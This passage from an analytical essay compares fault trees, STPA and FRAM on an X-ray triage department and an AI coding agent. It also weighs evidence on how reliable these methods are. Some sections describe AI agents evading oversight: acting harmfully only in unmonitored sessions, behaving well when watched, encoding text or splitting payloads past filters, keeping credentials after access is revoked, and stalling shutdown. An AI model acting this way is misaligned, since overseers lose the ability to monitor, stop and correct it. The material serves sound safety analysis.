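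People's errors overlap too. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. Their programs failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the entrance test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

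When three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three had no failures. But a rough calculation from these figures suggests that the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs if the programs had failed independently.

Using different models is better than using copies of one. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was below 30 per cent.

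This matters to the company in the FRAM model because it uses AI to write the code, to review it and to monitor the sessions. Carlucci and colleagues mention that the reviewer and the monitor may share blind spots with the agent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated what such overlap costs. They found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula for the effective number of independent judges, where n is the actual number and ρ the average correlation, gives:

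n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

This matches the researchers' own estimate that the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

Buying the monitor from another developer may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests this is because the models share much of their internet training text and have similar fine-tuning and architectures. Some of the models had probably seen some of the answers in training, which could distort the correlations. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the problem could get worse as models improve.

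None of these studies measures the company's arrangement. *The Specification as Quality Gate* notes that none of the studies it reviewed had tested a setup in which a model writes code and a model then reviews it, with no outside check. A second review by the same model can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two such reviews shared 52 per cent of their combined findings, so each found defects that the other missed. But this overlap does not show how many defects both reviews missed.

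A FRAM analyst could show that code generation, review and monitoring depend on the same model by adding a function such as "to train the model" and coupling it to all three. But the trained model does not change during a task, so under Hollnagel's rule the added function is a background function, and analysts do not look for variability in those. The other three functions can still fail together, because one unusual piece of code may cause errors in all of them. An analyst who simulates the system should therefore draw each task's difficulty first, then use it to set all three error rates. Drawing the errors independently will make the safeguards look much stronger than they are.

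### Agents that work against the controls

FRAM also assumes good intentions. According to the glossary, "the intention is always to do something right and never to do something wrong". Carlucci and colleagues say that FRAM covers variability from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, but not deliberate optimisation against the controls. None of their four patterns requires the agent to have a hidden aim.

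Monitoring coverage illustrates the difference. The paper cites OpenAI's report that it monitors about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic. If an agent's harmful mistakes occur at random, about one in 1,000 will go unmonitored. But an agent that could recognise the unmonitored sessions, and wanted to avoid detection, could act harmfully only in those. Coverage would still be 99.9 per cent, but monitoring would catch none of these actions. For such an agent, the analyst therefore has to consider the worst gap it could find rather than an average over ordinary variation.

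Strategic behaviour also makes ordinary work less informative, which undermines the Safety-II approach of learning from successes. If an agent behaves well because it can tell that someone is watching, its good sessions show little about what it would do unobserved, no matter how many are watched.

Damping has a similar problem. In the X-ray department, a 40-minute limit on waiting reduces the effect of the ranking model's errors, and the errors do not change in response. A strategic agent may find a way around a new barrier, so the analyst cannot estimate the barrier's benefit from how the agent behaved before the barrier was added.

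This can happen even if the agent doesn't want to cause harm. If its training rewards finished tasks, it may learn to get around a restriction that keeps it from finishing one. The sources behind the FRAM model contain examples, such as OpenAI's reports of agents that encoded text to disguise it or split up a forbidden payload. In July 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

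People also cheat sometimes, so FRAM would be a poor tool for investigating fraud in a hospital. For agents, companies can add tests that FRAM does not provide, such as control evaluations, in which researchers instruct an agent to sabotage a pull request and check whether the monitor flags it. FRAM could help them decide where to run these tests, because permission exceptions that accumulate through ordinary drift are also openings that an agent could deliberately exploit.

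### Logs that could test the patterns

Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so their model shows work-as-imagined rather than work-as-done, and their four patterns are hypotheses. They say themselves that they have not confirmed that any of them occurs. A company could test them with records like these:

| Pattern | Records to collect | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
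|---|---|---|---|
| Control drift | Dated changes to permissions, monitoring rules and review requirements; pull requests per reviewer; results for planted faults | Several safeguards loosen over the same months, and more planted faults get through | The safeguards change in different directions, or still catch as many faults |
| Model swap | The monitor's results on known misconduct by the old and new models | The monitor catches a smaller share straight after the upgrade | The share stays the same |
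| Codebase saturation | Who or what wrote each test, and which faults it catches | Agents' tests miss more of the agents' faults than people's tests do, and total misses rise with the agents' share | Both kinds of test catch the same faults |
| Rationale-anchored review | The order in which reviewers open the rationale and the code; results for planted faults | Reviewers miss more faults when they read the rationale first | The order makes no difference |

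Planted faults are mistakes that the company deliberately inserts into a safe copy of its system, so that it knows the right answer. Without them, ordinary logs are ambiguous. If the monitor raises 20 alerts a week before an upgrade and 10 afterwards, the new model may be safer or the monitor may be missing more. If analysts gave the monitor 100 sessions of known misconduct from each model, and it caught 80 from the old one and 60 from the new one, that would be good evidence for the model-swap pattern.

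The company needs both the dates and the results for planted faults to confirm control drift, because analysts may have relaxed several rules in the same month because the agent got better, which would be harmless. Testing for saturation requires records of authorship from the start, since it may be impossible to work out years later who wrote a particular test.

Anchoring is the hardest to confirm from logs alone. Reviewers who open the code before the rationale may be more careful, and would catch more faults whichever they read first. The company should therefore randomly choose which reviewers see the rationale first, and plant the same faults in the code both groups review.

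Logs can also reveal some work-as-done that no policy document describes. If a developer approves a 200-line change two seconds after it appears, she has not read it. The log does not show whether she was rushed, trusted the agent or had already discussed the change with a colleague, so an analyst would still have to ask her.

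## The same system analysed with a fault tree, STPA and FRAM

Carlucci and his co-authors analysed their coding agent with STPA and FRAM but decided against a fault tree. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* argues that fault trees trace harm to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. Analysing one small system with all three methods is a good way to test that argument. The X-ray department is suitable because no part of it broke on the evening of the collapsed lung.

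### The fault tree

The analyst first has to choose a top event. The 60-minute limit applies only to scans in the urgent section, so the most worrying case is an urgent scan that the model ranks too low and the radiologist then reads late. An AND gate joins two events: "model misses the urgent scan" and "scan read after more than 60 minutes". Suppose, in new round figures, that the model misses 5 per cent of urgent scans and the radiologist reads 10 per cent of urgent scans late. If the two events are independent, the probability of the top event is:

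0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

But a miss pushes the scan down the queue, which makes a late reading more likely. If the radiologist reads 60 per cent of the missed scans late, the probability is six times higher:

0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03

For 1,000 urgent scans, the two assumptions give:

| | Independent | Dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the model and read late | 5 | 30 |
| Missed by the model but read in time | 45 | 20 |
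| Ranked correctly but read late | 95 | 70 |
| Ranked correctly and read in time | 855 | 880 |

In both columns, the model misses 50 scans and the radiologist reads 100 late. A hospital that measures only these two rates cannot tell which column describes it. It also has to count the scans that the model misses and the radiologist reads late.

Leveson gives an example of the same mistake from the chemical plant at Bhopal in India, where a gas release killed thousands of people in 1984. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep its most dangerous chemical stable, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare tower to burn off the rest. Multiplying the failure probabilities of these devices would have made a major release look practically impossible. But the company was under pressure to cut costs. It had switched off the refrigeration unit, and the scrubber and flare tower were out of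 operation for lack of maintenance.

An analyst can add this kind of dependence to the tree, as with the flood that disables the backup generator, but only after learning about it from logs, staff or another method. Here she would replace 0.10 with 0.60.

The events in a tree need not be failures either. After the accident, the analyst could add "image arrives after the radiologist has skimmed the list" as a basic event, even though the network delay was within its limit. Carlucci and colleagues' objection to fault trees therefore applies more to how analysts usually draw them than to the diagram itself. Their argument against putting probabilities on loss of control is stronger. Analysts of cyber attacks have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of threat intelligence, but loss of control has no established list of steps and no past catastrophes from which to estimate rates.

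The X-ray department does have rates, so its manager can use the tree to compare remedies. A model that missed half as many urgent scans would reduce the probability of a late reading to 0.025 × 0.60 = 0.015. If the software instead moved every scan to the top after 40 minutes, and this cut late readings of missed scans to 10 per cent, the probability would fall to 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. On these figures, the 40-minute rule would prevent 25 late readings in every 1,000 urgent scans and the better model would prevent 15. STPA and FRAM do not provide this comparison.

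### STPA

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes STPA as similar to fault tree analysis but covering a broader set of scenarios. For the X-ray department, the loss is that a patient dies or suffers lasting injury because treatment comes too late. The hazard is that an urgent scan stays unread for more than 60 minutes.

The analyst then turns the hazard into constraints. Carlucci and colleagues write three for each hazard in their study. The hospital's could be:

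- No urgent scan may stay unread for more than 60 minutes.
- If one does, the department must detect it and have someone read it immediately.
- If a patient has come to harm, the department must find any other scans delayed in the same way and correct the cause.

Next she draws the control structure, shown here as a table:

| Controller | Controlled process | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
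| Managers | Software and radiologist | Set the urgency threshold, reading rule and rota | Average waiting times in the urgent section |
| Ranking software | Order of the list | Put a scan in the urgent or the lower section | None on whether earlier rankings were right |
| Radiologist | Reading of scans | Open a scan; send a report | Ranked list; request forms |

The radiologist's report would show that the software had ranked a scan too low, but it goes only to the ward. The managers see waiting times only for scans that the software has marked as urgent, so their figures could look excellent while urgent scans it missed wait for hours. An STPA analyst checks the feedback to every controller and so would look for this kind of gap. The FRAM table also shows the report going to the ward, but a FRAM analyst has no particular reason to ask why it does not return to the ranking function.

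Two unsafe control actions follow from the table:

1. The software puts an urgent scan in the lower section.
2. The radiologist opens an urgent scan more than 60 minutes after it joined the list.

In the first case, giving the command causes the hazard, and in the second, the command is mistimed. In one possible loss scenario for the second case, the radiologist skims the whole list at 7:00 and concludes that nothing in the lower section is urgent. The scan of the collapsed lung arrives at 7:04. Her process model is now out of date, and the screen does not mark scans that have arrived since she last looked. The emergency department calls her away, and when she returns she reads from the top, as the rule requires. New urgent scans keep joining the list above the patient's scan, and the patient deteriorates before she reaches it.

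Thomas's formal approach to scenarios makes the analyst look for four kinds of explanation. In this department they could be:

- The radiologist has correct information but acts unsafely, for example by seeing the words "sudden breathlessness" and still following the reading rule.
- Her information is wrong or late, as in the scenario above.
- She takes the right action but it does not get through. She moves the scan to the top of the list, for instance, and the software fails to save the change.
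- Her action gets through but does not have the expected effect, because the ward doctor is in the operating theatre when the report arrives.

The hospital can turn these scenarios into requirements before an accident happens. For example, the software must mark new arrivals and alert someone when a scan in either section has waited 40 minutes. An analyst who worked only from written procedures would not know about the skim, so her scenario would be less exact. But she could still reach the requirement for an alert, because there are many other reasons the radiologist might wrongly believe a scan can wait.

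The first unsafe control action is harder to explain, because nobody can read a ranking rule off the parameters of the X-ray model the way engineers can read the rule a lander's computer uses to decide that it is on the ground. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes DeepSTPA, an extension for systems with learned components. Without such an extension, the analyst can treat the model as a controller that sometimes gets the ranking wrong, and concentrate on how the rest of the department would find out about the error.

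### FRAM

The FRAM analysis of the same evening showed how the lower urgency threshold, the emergency cover and the network delay combined to leave the scan unread for three hours. An STPA analyst could list "managers lower the threshold while the radiologist also covers the emergency department" as an unsafe control action, but she would have to think of that combination herself. A FRAM analyst who traces the threshold's effects through the ranking function reaches the reading function, which also depends on the emergency cover.

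FRAM can also miss hazards, such as a software fault that deletes one scan in 50,000. Staff may never have seen this happen, so interviews about ordinary work will not reveal it, and no normal variation leads up to it. An STPA analyst would at least ask what happens if the software never puts a scan on the list.

The three analyses differ as follows:

| | Fault tree | STPA | FRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
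| Unit of analysis | An event that occurs or does not | A control action and the feedback behind it | A function and its couplings |
| Cause of loss | A combination of events sufficient for the top event | Inadequate control of a hazard | Ordinary variations that combine |
| Adaptation | Appears only as an event, such as "radiologist does not catch the scan" | Changes in what controllers believe and do, judged against the constraints | Part of the description of normal work |
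| Time | Absent from an ordinary tree, except in thresholds such as 60 minutes | Commands and feedback that come too early or too late, or last too long | Early and late outputs, deadlines and the order of activities |
| Output | Minimal cut sets and a probability | Unsafe control actions, loss scenarios and safety requirements | A map of couplings, with variations to monitor, damp or encourage |
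| Likely to miss | Dependence that nobody has identified | Informal work that nobody has put in the control structure | Rare faults that leave no trace in everyday work |

### Published comparisons

*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) considers four methods for an automatic emergency braking system, which detects objects on the road, warns the driver of a possible collision and brakes partly or fully if necessary. In HAZOP (hazard and operability study), analysts look for ways the system could deviate from what its designers intended. In FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), they list the ways each part could fail and score them. Sun and colleagues evaluated the four methods with the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, a framework researchers normally use to study whether people will adopt a new technology. They also discuss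 each method's advantages and whether the methods could be combined. The framework is suited to judging whether engineers would find a method practical, but they could find it practical even if it overlooks a serious hazard.

Demmer, Tecklenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of STPA and FRAM*, took more care to keep the two analyses separate. One author applied FRAM and another applied STPA to the same published model, and they compared results only after finishing. In the model, people harvest a natural resource such as water and pay fees to a provider, who maintains the infrastructure they use. The researchers were interested in delays. For example, a canal may become unusable if the provider is slow to repair it, and users may take too much water if they learn too late that it is running out.

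Neither diagram showed these delays clearly. The FRAM analyst had to think about timing to put the activities in sequence, but still had to know beforehand what would happen if one was late. The STPA analyst drew three control loops, and the possible delays became apparent only later in the analysis. Demmer and colleagues write that STPA's step for finding unsafe control actions does not explicitly consider missing or delayed commands. They are mistaken, because an analyst following the standard procedure asks about both.

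The study concluded that the methods led to similar findings and that neither was preferable. This is weak evidence because each method had only one analyst, so nobody can separate the method's effect from the analyst's. The FRAM analysis was also incomplete because the analyst increased or decreased one function at a time and did not look for resonance, which is the main basis for claiming that FRAM finds something different.

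Demmer and colleagues also summarise earlier comparisons. In 2019, Qiao and colleagues studied coal mine incidents and found STPA more comprehensive but FRAM's diagrams easier to understand. The same year, Yousefi and colleagues compared the methods on a refinery accident and found that STPA defined the hierarchy of control, while FRAM gave a broader view of how effects spread. In 2021, de Linhares and colleagues studied a fatal submarine accident and judged the methods complementary. In all three studies, the events had already happened and the analysts knew what they had to explain, which made the test easier than finding the same problems in advance.

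Toda, Matsubara and Takada (2018) combined FRAM and STPA in *FRAM/STPA*. They began with a FRAM model and applied STPA's four possibilities (command not given, given, mistimed or wrongly prolonged) to every aspect of every function. For each deviation, they recorded the local effect, the system-wide effect and a severity of 1, 5 or 9. They later added "too much" and "too little" to cover variation in precision.

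Their first test was a railway crossing system that uses sensors to detect a train, then lowers the gate and sounds an alarm. The combined method found that the alarm function could react so slowly that the train arrives before the alarm sounds, a hazard their comparison STPA had missed. But the combined method missed other hazards that the STPA had found, such as the system ignoring the signal from the wrong sensor. Toda and colleagues explain that their FRAM model contained functions rather than components, so it did not distinguish one sensor from another. The late alarm is not strong evidence of an advantage over STPA, because STPA includes "too late" among the possibilities to check, and a thorough analyst should have found the hazard.

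Their second test was a car changing lanes. The prompt "too much" helped identify the possibility that the car overestimates the width of a gap and moves into it. Such prompts could help with machine learning, since a model's output is often slightly wrong rather than missing.

The combined method takes a lot of work. The X-ray model has six foreground functions with 21 aspects filled in, so applying six prompts to each aspect would give 126 questions. The overtaking model, with 210 foreground functions, would give thousands. Toda and colleagues examine each deviation separately and leave small variations and combinations of deviations for future work. Their method gives FRAM users a systematic way to find hazards, but it leaves out functional resonance, which was the reason for using FRAM.

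### What STPA found in the coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues provide the closest comparison for AI. Their STPA has three controllers: the safety and security staff, the software engineer and the agent. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. The safety staff can also stop it, or replace its output with a trusted model's answer. The agent writes code and runs commands, and the company's codebase is the controlled process.

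The researchers derived 22 unsafe control actions from seven control actions. In their main example, the safety staff stop the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. This could happen because the company requires several approvals before anyone can stop an agent, or because the warning reaches the staff late. If an agent acts every 10 seconds and its monitor takes 30 minutes to report, the agent will have taken 180 more actions before the warning arrives.

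A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked. A separate instance of the model then grouped them into 35 general types. Several concern a stop command or a restriction that does not work as expected:

- The engineer stops the agent, but other processes that the agent started keep running.
- The engineer removes a permission, but the agent still has a saved credential that gives it access.
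- The stop command needs the agent's cooperation, so an agent that does not respond can put it off indefinitely.
- The harmful code has already entered an automated pipeline when the command arrives.

The FRAM model of the same company has no function for stopping the agent, so nobody could have found these problems by following its couplings. A FRAM analyst could add such a function, but FRAM models everyday work, in which people rarely make an emergency stop. An STPA analyst considers every command, whether or not anyone uses it.

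FRAM contributed the four patterns in which working safeguards gradually or suddenly lose their effect. These partly overlap with the STPA scenarios, which include staff who grow used to harmless alarms and stop reacting to real ones. FRAM's control drift pattern adds that permissions, review and monitoring may all loosen under the same pressures. STPA also identified the hazard of an agent influencing the tests used to evaluate it, and FRAM's codebase saturation pattern describes how this could happen through ordinary work.

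The researchers used a third method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), in which analysts look for gaps and contradictions in a description of how an organisation intends to control a system. They compiled the description from AI companies' safety frameworks, other public documents and laws. In these sources they found someone who could expand an AI system's deployment before a full audit, but nobody with the matching authority to restrict it. They also found controls, such as sandboxes, with no mention of who keeps the rules behind them up to date. A company may have assigned these jobs without publishing it, so an auditor would need to ask about the gaps.

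The same team ran all three methods in parallel, so expectations from one analysis could have influenced another. The comparison shows that the methods led the team to different problems, but it doesn't show which problems matter most in a real company.

### Adaptation and drift in STPA

Readers of these comparisons could easily conclude that STPA ignores adaptation. Toda and colleagues compare FRAM with STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, in a table that leaves variability blank for STAMP. Demmer and colleagues associate STPA with work as planned and FRAM with work as people do it.

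But Leveson assumes that human and automated controllers continually vary their behaviour and adapt to circumstances. Their process models change as they receive feedback, and accidents often happen when those models no longer match reality. Suppose the X-ray radiologist skims the lower section for 200 evenings without finding anything urgent. She may conclude that the ranking model doesn't miss urgent scans, and stop skimming. An STPA analyst can record this as a change in her process model and ask what feedback would correct it, such as a monthly list of the scans that the ranking model placed too low.

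STAMP also covers slow movement towards greater risk. Leveson illustrates this with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. After the early test flights, NASA had declared the shuttle operational and reduced or merged several of its safety groups. Successful launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more often. Engineers kept finding and fixing problems, which encouraged the belief that they had already dealt with the important ones. Because no accident immediately followed the safety cuts, they seemed harmless and further cuts became easier to justify.

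An STPA analyst starts from constraints that somebody must enforce, then looks for adaptations that could break them. A FRAM analyst starts from how people get the work done, and may find a useful adaptation before anyone has stated the constraint it protects. For example, the FRAM analyst is more likely to discover that the radiologist skims, while the STPA analyst is more likely to notice that the radiologist has stopped skimming if the analyst already knows that the skim matters.

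STPA is also better suited to an agent that deceives its overseers. Leveson points out that a process model can be wrong by accident or because someone deliberately corrupted it, and that the analyst can treat both cases the same way. Her example is Stuxnet, malware that gave the controller of Iranian centrifuges a false process model in which they were spinning too slowly, so it sped them up and wore them out. The scenarios for the coding agent likewise include false feedback and evasive action just before a shutdown. FRAM assumes that everyone is trying to do the work well, so it gives an analyst no reason to look for such scenarios.

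### Leveson's objections to functional resonance

Leveson's criticism of FRAM is separate from her criticism of Safety-II. She says she has no experience with FRAM and cannot evaluate it. She also considered only Hollnagel's two books on Safety-II. Her complaint that she found no accidents explained by functional resonance therefore does not cover his 2012 book on FRAM. Her arguments about the underlying ideas still deserve an answer.

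She argues that FRAM is a way to write a specification, not to analyse one. It resembles SADT, a diagram language from the 1960s that also breaks a process into functions with inputs, outputs and controls. She had found no method for analysing a finished FRAM model, though she allowed that one might exist. Toda and colleagues had published their method two years earlier, and Patriarca and colleagues had published their simulation three years earlier. Both have serious limits, but they do analyse FRAM models. Her point applies better to a study that ends with the diagram, because hospital staff cannot tell from the diagram alone which delay to worry about.

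Her strongest objection is that functional resonance cannot explain every accident. Moisture can corrode a tank until the metal weakens and the tank explodes, and a leak of brake fluid can stop a car's brakes from working. Both accidents can be explained without reference to anyone's approximate adjustments. A part can fail even between careful inspections, so it would not be enough for a defender of FRAM to reply that people had probably postponed one. Hollnagel's supporters should concede that functional resonance explains only some accidents. FRAM would still be useful as a method, since an analyst who suspects corrosion can use another one.

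Leveson also denies that functional resonance is an alternative to linear causality, and says that Hollnagel confuses two meanings of "nonlinear". In mathematics, it means that an effect is out of proportion to its cause, while in accident models it means that the causes do not form a simple sequence. In the X-ray case, one more urgent scan an hour added either six minutes or an hour to the wait, depending on where the radiologist was, so the effect was nonlinear in the mathematical sense. But the evening's events still form a simple sequence, in which the image arrives late, the radiologist misses it and the scan waits. Some FRAM models contain loops, such as the one in which an agent reads its own earlier code, so her objection does not apply to all of them.

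She thinks the theory covers only people and would lead investigators to blame operators. Neither criticism applies to FRAM as a notation, because a machine can perform a function and no operator is blamed in either the X-ray model or the coding-agent model. But Hollnagel's default assumption about technology does direct attention towards people.

Finally, Leveson objects that FRAM assumes the analyst understands the couplings, when accidents often come from interactions that nobody understood. This is a real weakness. The X-ray model would leave out the skim if the analyst never heard about it. STPA shares the weakness, because an analyst can't draw a controller or feedback path she doesn't know about. But she has some protection because she starts from the hazard, so she can require an alert for any scan that waits too long, whatever the reason.

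### Choosing and combining the methods

The researchers who recommend combining the methods disagree about the order. Demmer and colleagues would use STPA first, to prevent foreseeable hazards, and then FRAM, to study how people cope with disruptions nobody can prevent. Carlucci and colleagues suggest STECA, then STPA, then FRAM, and say this order should be tested. Toda and colleagues would begin with their FRAM-based method while designers are still deciding what the system should do, and use STPA once the designers have chosen the components.

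A hospital that is buying a new system can still change the design, so it should start with STPA and put the resulting requirements in the contract. A hospital whose staff have used a system for years should start with FRAM, because the documented control structure may no longer match how they work. Designers who have only a list of functions can apply Toda's prompts to it. A fault tree is useful once the hospital can define a specific event and measure the rates, or when a regulator requires a probability.

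Few organisations will have time to use all three methods. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and asked for their first reactions to STPA and FMEA. They concluded that both methods could give such work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. A hospital with time for only one method should probably choose STPA if a single mistake could kill someone and the design can still change. FRAM is the better choice if the system is already in use and staff have found ways around its faults.

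If the hospital can use all three methods, each analysis can improve the next. Suppose it has bought the X-ray software with an alert for scans in the urgent section only. A FRAM analyst interviews the radiologist and learns about the skim at 7:00. An STPA analyst adds the skim to the control structure, asks what happens if it is done too early, and proposes that the radiologist repeat it whenever she returns from the emergency department. The hospital tries this for a month and finds that the share of missed scans read late falls from 60 to 30 per cent. The fault tree then gives 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, so repeating the skim halves the risk, as would buying a model that misses half as many urgent scans.

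## Evidence on whether the methods are reliable and improve safety

The hospital in the last example checked the repeated skim by counting late scans for a month. Researchers have seldom checked the methods themselves this way. Before paying for a FRAM analysis, a hospital would want to know whether two analysts would reach the same conclusions, whether their model would match how the department works, and whether patients would come to less harm afterwards. Each question needs its own evidence, because analysts who all rely on the same outdated procedure can agree with one another and still be wrong about the work, and an accurate model won't help patients if nobody acts on it.

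### Whether analysts agree

A method is reliable if different analysts get the same result from it, or if one analyst gets the same result twice. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose two analysts each mark 6 of the X-ray model's 18 couplings as critical, and 3 of their choices are the same. They also agree on 9 couplings that are not critical, so they agree on 12 of the 18, or 67 per cent. But two people who each picked six couplings at random would agree on 56 per cent on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then:

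κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.667 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.25

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

FRAM had no reliability figure in 2022, when Grabbe and two co-authors published an article on how to test FRAM models, and they did not produce one. They argue that repeating an analysis and comparing the results is the wrong test for FRAM, because the method sets no standard for how much detail to include and depends heavily on the team. Different users, or the same user on another occasion, are therefore unlikely to produce the same model. They recommend combining several sources of data instead, such as documents, interviews and observation.

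Their prediction is probably right, but that is a reason to measure the disagreement. The same article accepts that a method can be valid only if it is reliable. Two diagrams may differ harmlessly, such as when one analyst splits a function in two. It matters more if one analyst tells the hospital to hire a second reader and another tells it to replace the model. A fair test would have several teams study the same department separately and then compare their recommendations.

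Some indirect evidence suggests that different analysts would get different results from FRAM. In interviews and focus groups, 29 safety experts used various strategies to work out how variations might combine, whether or not they had used FRAM before. Identifying functional resonance depends on this step.

Studies of other methods have found limited reliability. In one study, thirty expert analysts tried three accident analysis methods, including CAST, which applies Leveson's accident model to investigations. All three produced only weak to moderate correlations. Agreement between analysts was significantly higher with CAST than with the others, but the study did not include FRAM, and CAST is a different procedure from STPA. A comparison of risk matrices, which many companies use to grade workplace hazards, found mostly low agreement, even when the same person repeated the assessment.

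### Testing the overtaking model in a simulator

Grabbe and his co-authors tested whether part of the overtaking model matched how people drive. They put 40 drivers in a simulator and disturbed one function at a time. In some drives, the slower car ahead braked abruptly, sped up and weaved. In others, the oncoming cars travelled at 120 km/h instead of 100.

The model made a prediction for each of the overtaking driver's functions that they examined. If a coupling ran to it from the disturbed function, the driver's performance should change, and otherwise it should not. The researchers measured some functions from driving data, such as the distance to the car ahead. For others, such as judging a gap, they asked the drivers to rate their own timing and precision. These are the results on a dry road without time pressure:

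| | Car ahead drives erratically | Oncoming cars drive faster |
|---|---|---|
| Functions examined | 28 | 15 |
| Change predicted and observed | 22 | 5 |
| Change predicted but not observed | 1 | 3 |
| No change predicted, but one observed | 5 | 4 |
| No change predicted and none observed | 0 | 3 |
| Correct predictions | 79% | 53% |

The researchers had set 70 per cent correct predictions as sufficient, so the model passed for the erratic car and failed for the faster oncoming cars. They also repeated the drives in fog and rain and with a truck in place of the slower car, and half the drivers had a countdown that pressed them to overtake early. Across the six combinations of conditions, 64 to 79 per cent of predictions were correct for the erratic vehicle ahead and 27 to 67 per cent for the faster oncoming cars.

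Even the 79 per cent is weaker than it looks. Performance changed on 27 of the 28 functions, so predicting a change on every function would have been right 96 per cent of the time. For the faster oncoming cars, the same prediction would have been right 60 per cent of the time. The model did worse than this prediction in both cases.

Such a guess cannot score well on the Matthews correlation coefficient. The researchers knew of this measure but considered it too harsh for a complex model. The counts above give a coefficient of −0.09 for the erratic car and 0.05 for the faster ones, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 no relation between prediction and result.

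The test may be part of the problem. The researchers counted a function as changed if its average difference between the disturbed and undisturbed drives was significantly larger than normal fluctuation. They ignored the direction of each difference and estimated normal fluctuation from a 95 per cent confidence interval, but a confidence interval for an average is much narrower than the spread of individual results. Two undisturbed drives by the same person might therefore have differed enough to count as a change. A second undisturbed drive would have shown how many functions the test counts as changed without a disturbance.

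The experiment neither confirms nor clearly refutes the couplings. It disturbed only two of the 210 foreground functions. People also drove the overtaking car every time, so the model's ratings of the automation remain untested.

### A hospital trial of FRAM

A Dutch trial came closest to measuring whether FRAM helps patients. *Can using the functional resonance analysis method* (van Dijk, Meulman and colleagues, 2021) planned it as a stepped-wedge trial, in which every ward eventually receives the intervention, starting at a randomly chosen time. Two more wards for each of three themes would start every two months, until about 30 wards had taken part. The researchers could then compare wards that had started with wards still waiting. If a national campaign improved care everywhere, the waiting wards would improve too, so the researchers would not attribute the change to FRAM.

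For each ward, the researchers would build one FRAM model from the hospital's protocols and another from interviews with about eight members of staff. The staff would then meet to discuss the differences and write a plan of action. The trial had these measures of compliance:

| Theme | Safety indicator |
|---|---|
| Frail older patients | Share of patients aged 70 or over whom staff screen within 24 hours for malnutrition, delirium, physical limitations and risk of falling |
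| High-risk medication | Share of doses that two members of staff check correctly, by their own account |
| Medication reconciliation at discharge | Share of discharged adults whose list of drugs staff have checked and corrected |

The researchers also planned to survey nurses about their resilience before and after the intervention. The protocol lists compliance and resilience as primary outcomes, but the trial's entry in the Dutch register Onderzoek met mensen lists them as secondary. The difference matters because readers judge a trial mainly by the outcome named as primary in advance.

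The indicators measure whether staff follow the protocol, so even a clear success would have been only indirect evidence about harm. They also fit Safety-II awkwardly, because a FRAM model may show that nurses have good reasons to depart from a protocol. The best response may then be to change the protocol, which would not necessarily increase compliance with the old one.

Researchers have a practical reason for measuring compliance, which is that harm is rare. During a national safety programme from 2008 to 2012, the share of Dutch patients with a preventable adverse event fell from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a simple trial needs this many patients in each group:

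n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in preventable harm from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent of patients would require about 6,100 patients in each group, and somebody would have to examine all their records. A trial that compared whole wards would need more patients, because those on the same ward share the same staff. The Dutch team did not calculate the sample size needed for its own outcomes and planned to include as many wards as it could, so a finding of no effect would have been hard to interpret.

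*Enhancing team process improvement* (van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner, 2026) reports on nine heart and orthopaedic wards that studied medication reconciliation, one of three themes. It gives no results for the other two. After the pandemic began, wards joined when they had time instead of in random order, so the researchers did not estimate the effect on the safety indicators. They also dropped the before-and-after comparison of nurses' resilience.

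The researchers interviewed 63 nurses, doctors and pharmacy technicians. The FRAM models of actual practice contained more activities and more people than the protocols, and the work was less linear. After the FRAM analysis, eight of the nine wards proposed or made improvements, and three of them had put a change into practice. On one ward, nurses had been phoning the pharmacy to ask about deliveries because they did not know that the answer was in the patient's file. They began checking the file instead. Only one ward completed the written action plan.

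This is reasonable evidence that FRAM can help staff notice differences between protocol and practice and agree on small changes. It doesn't show that they needed FRAM, because there was no comparison with wards whose staff discussed their protocol for the same amount of time without it. It also doesn't show whether patients left hospital with more accurate lists of drugs.

### Cooper's critique

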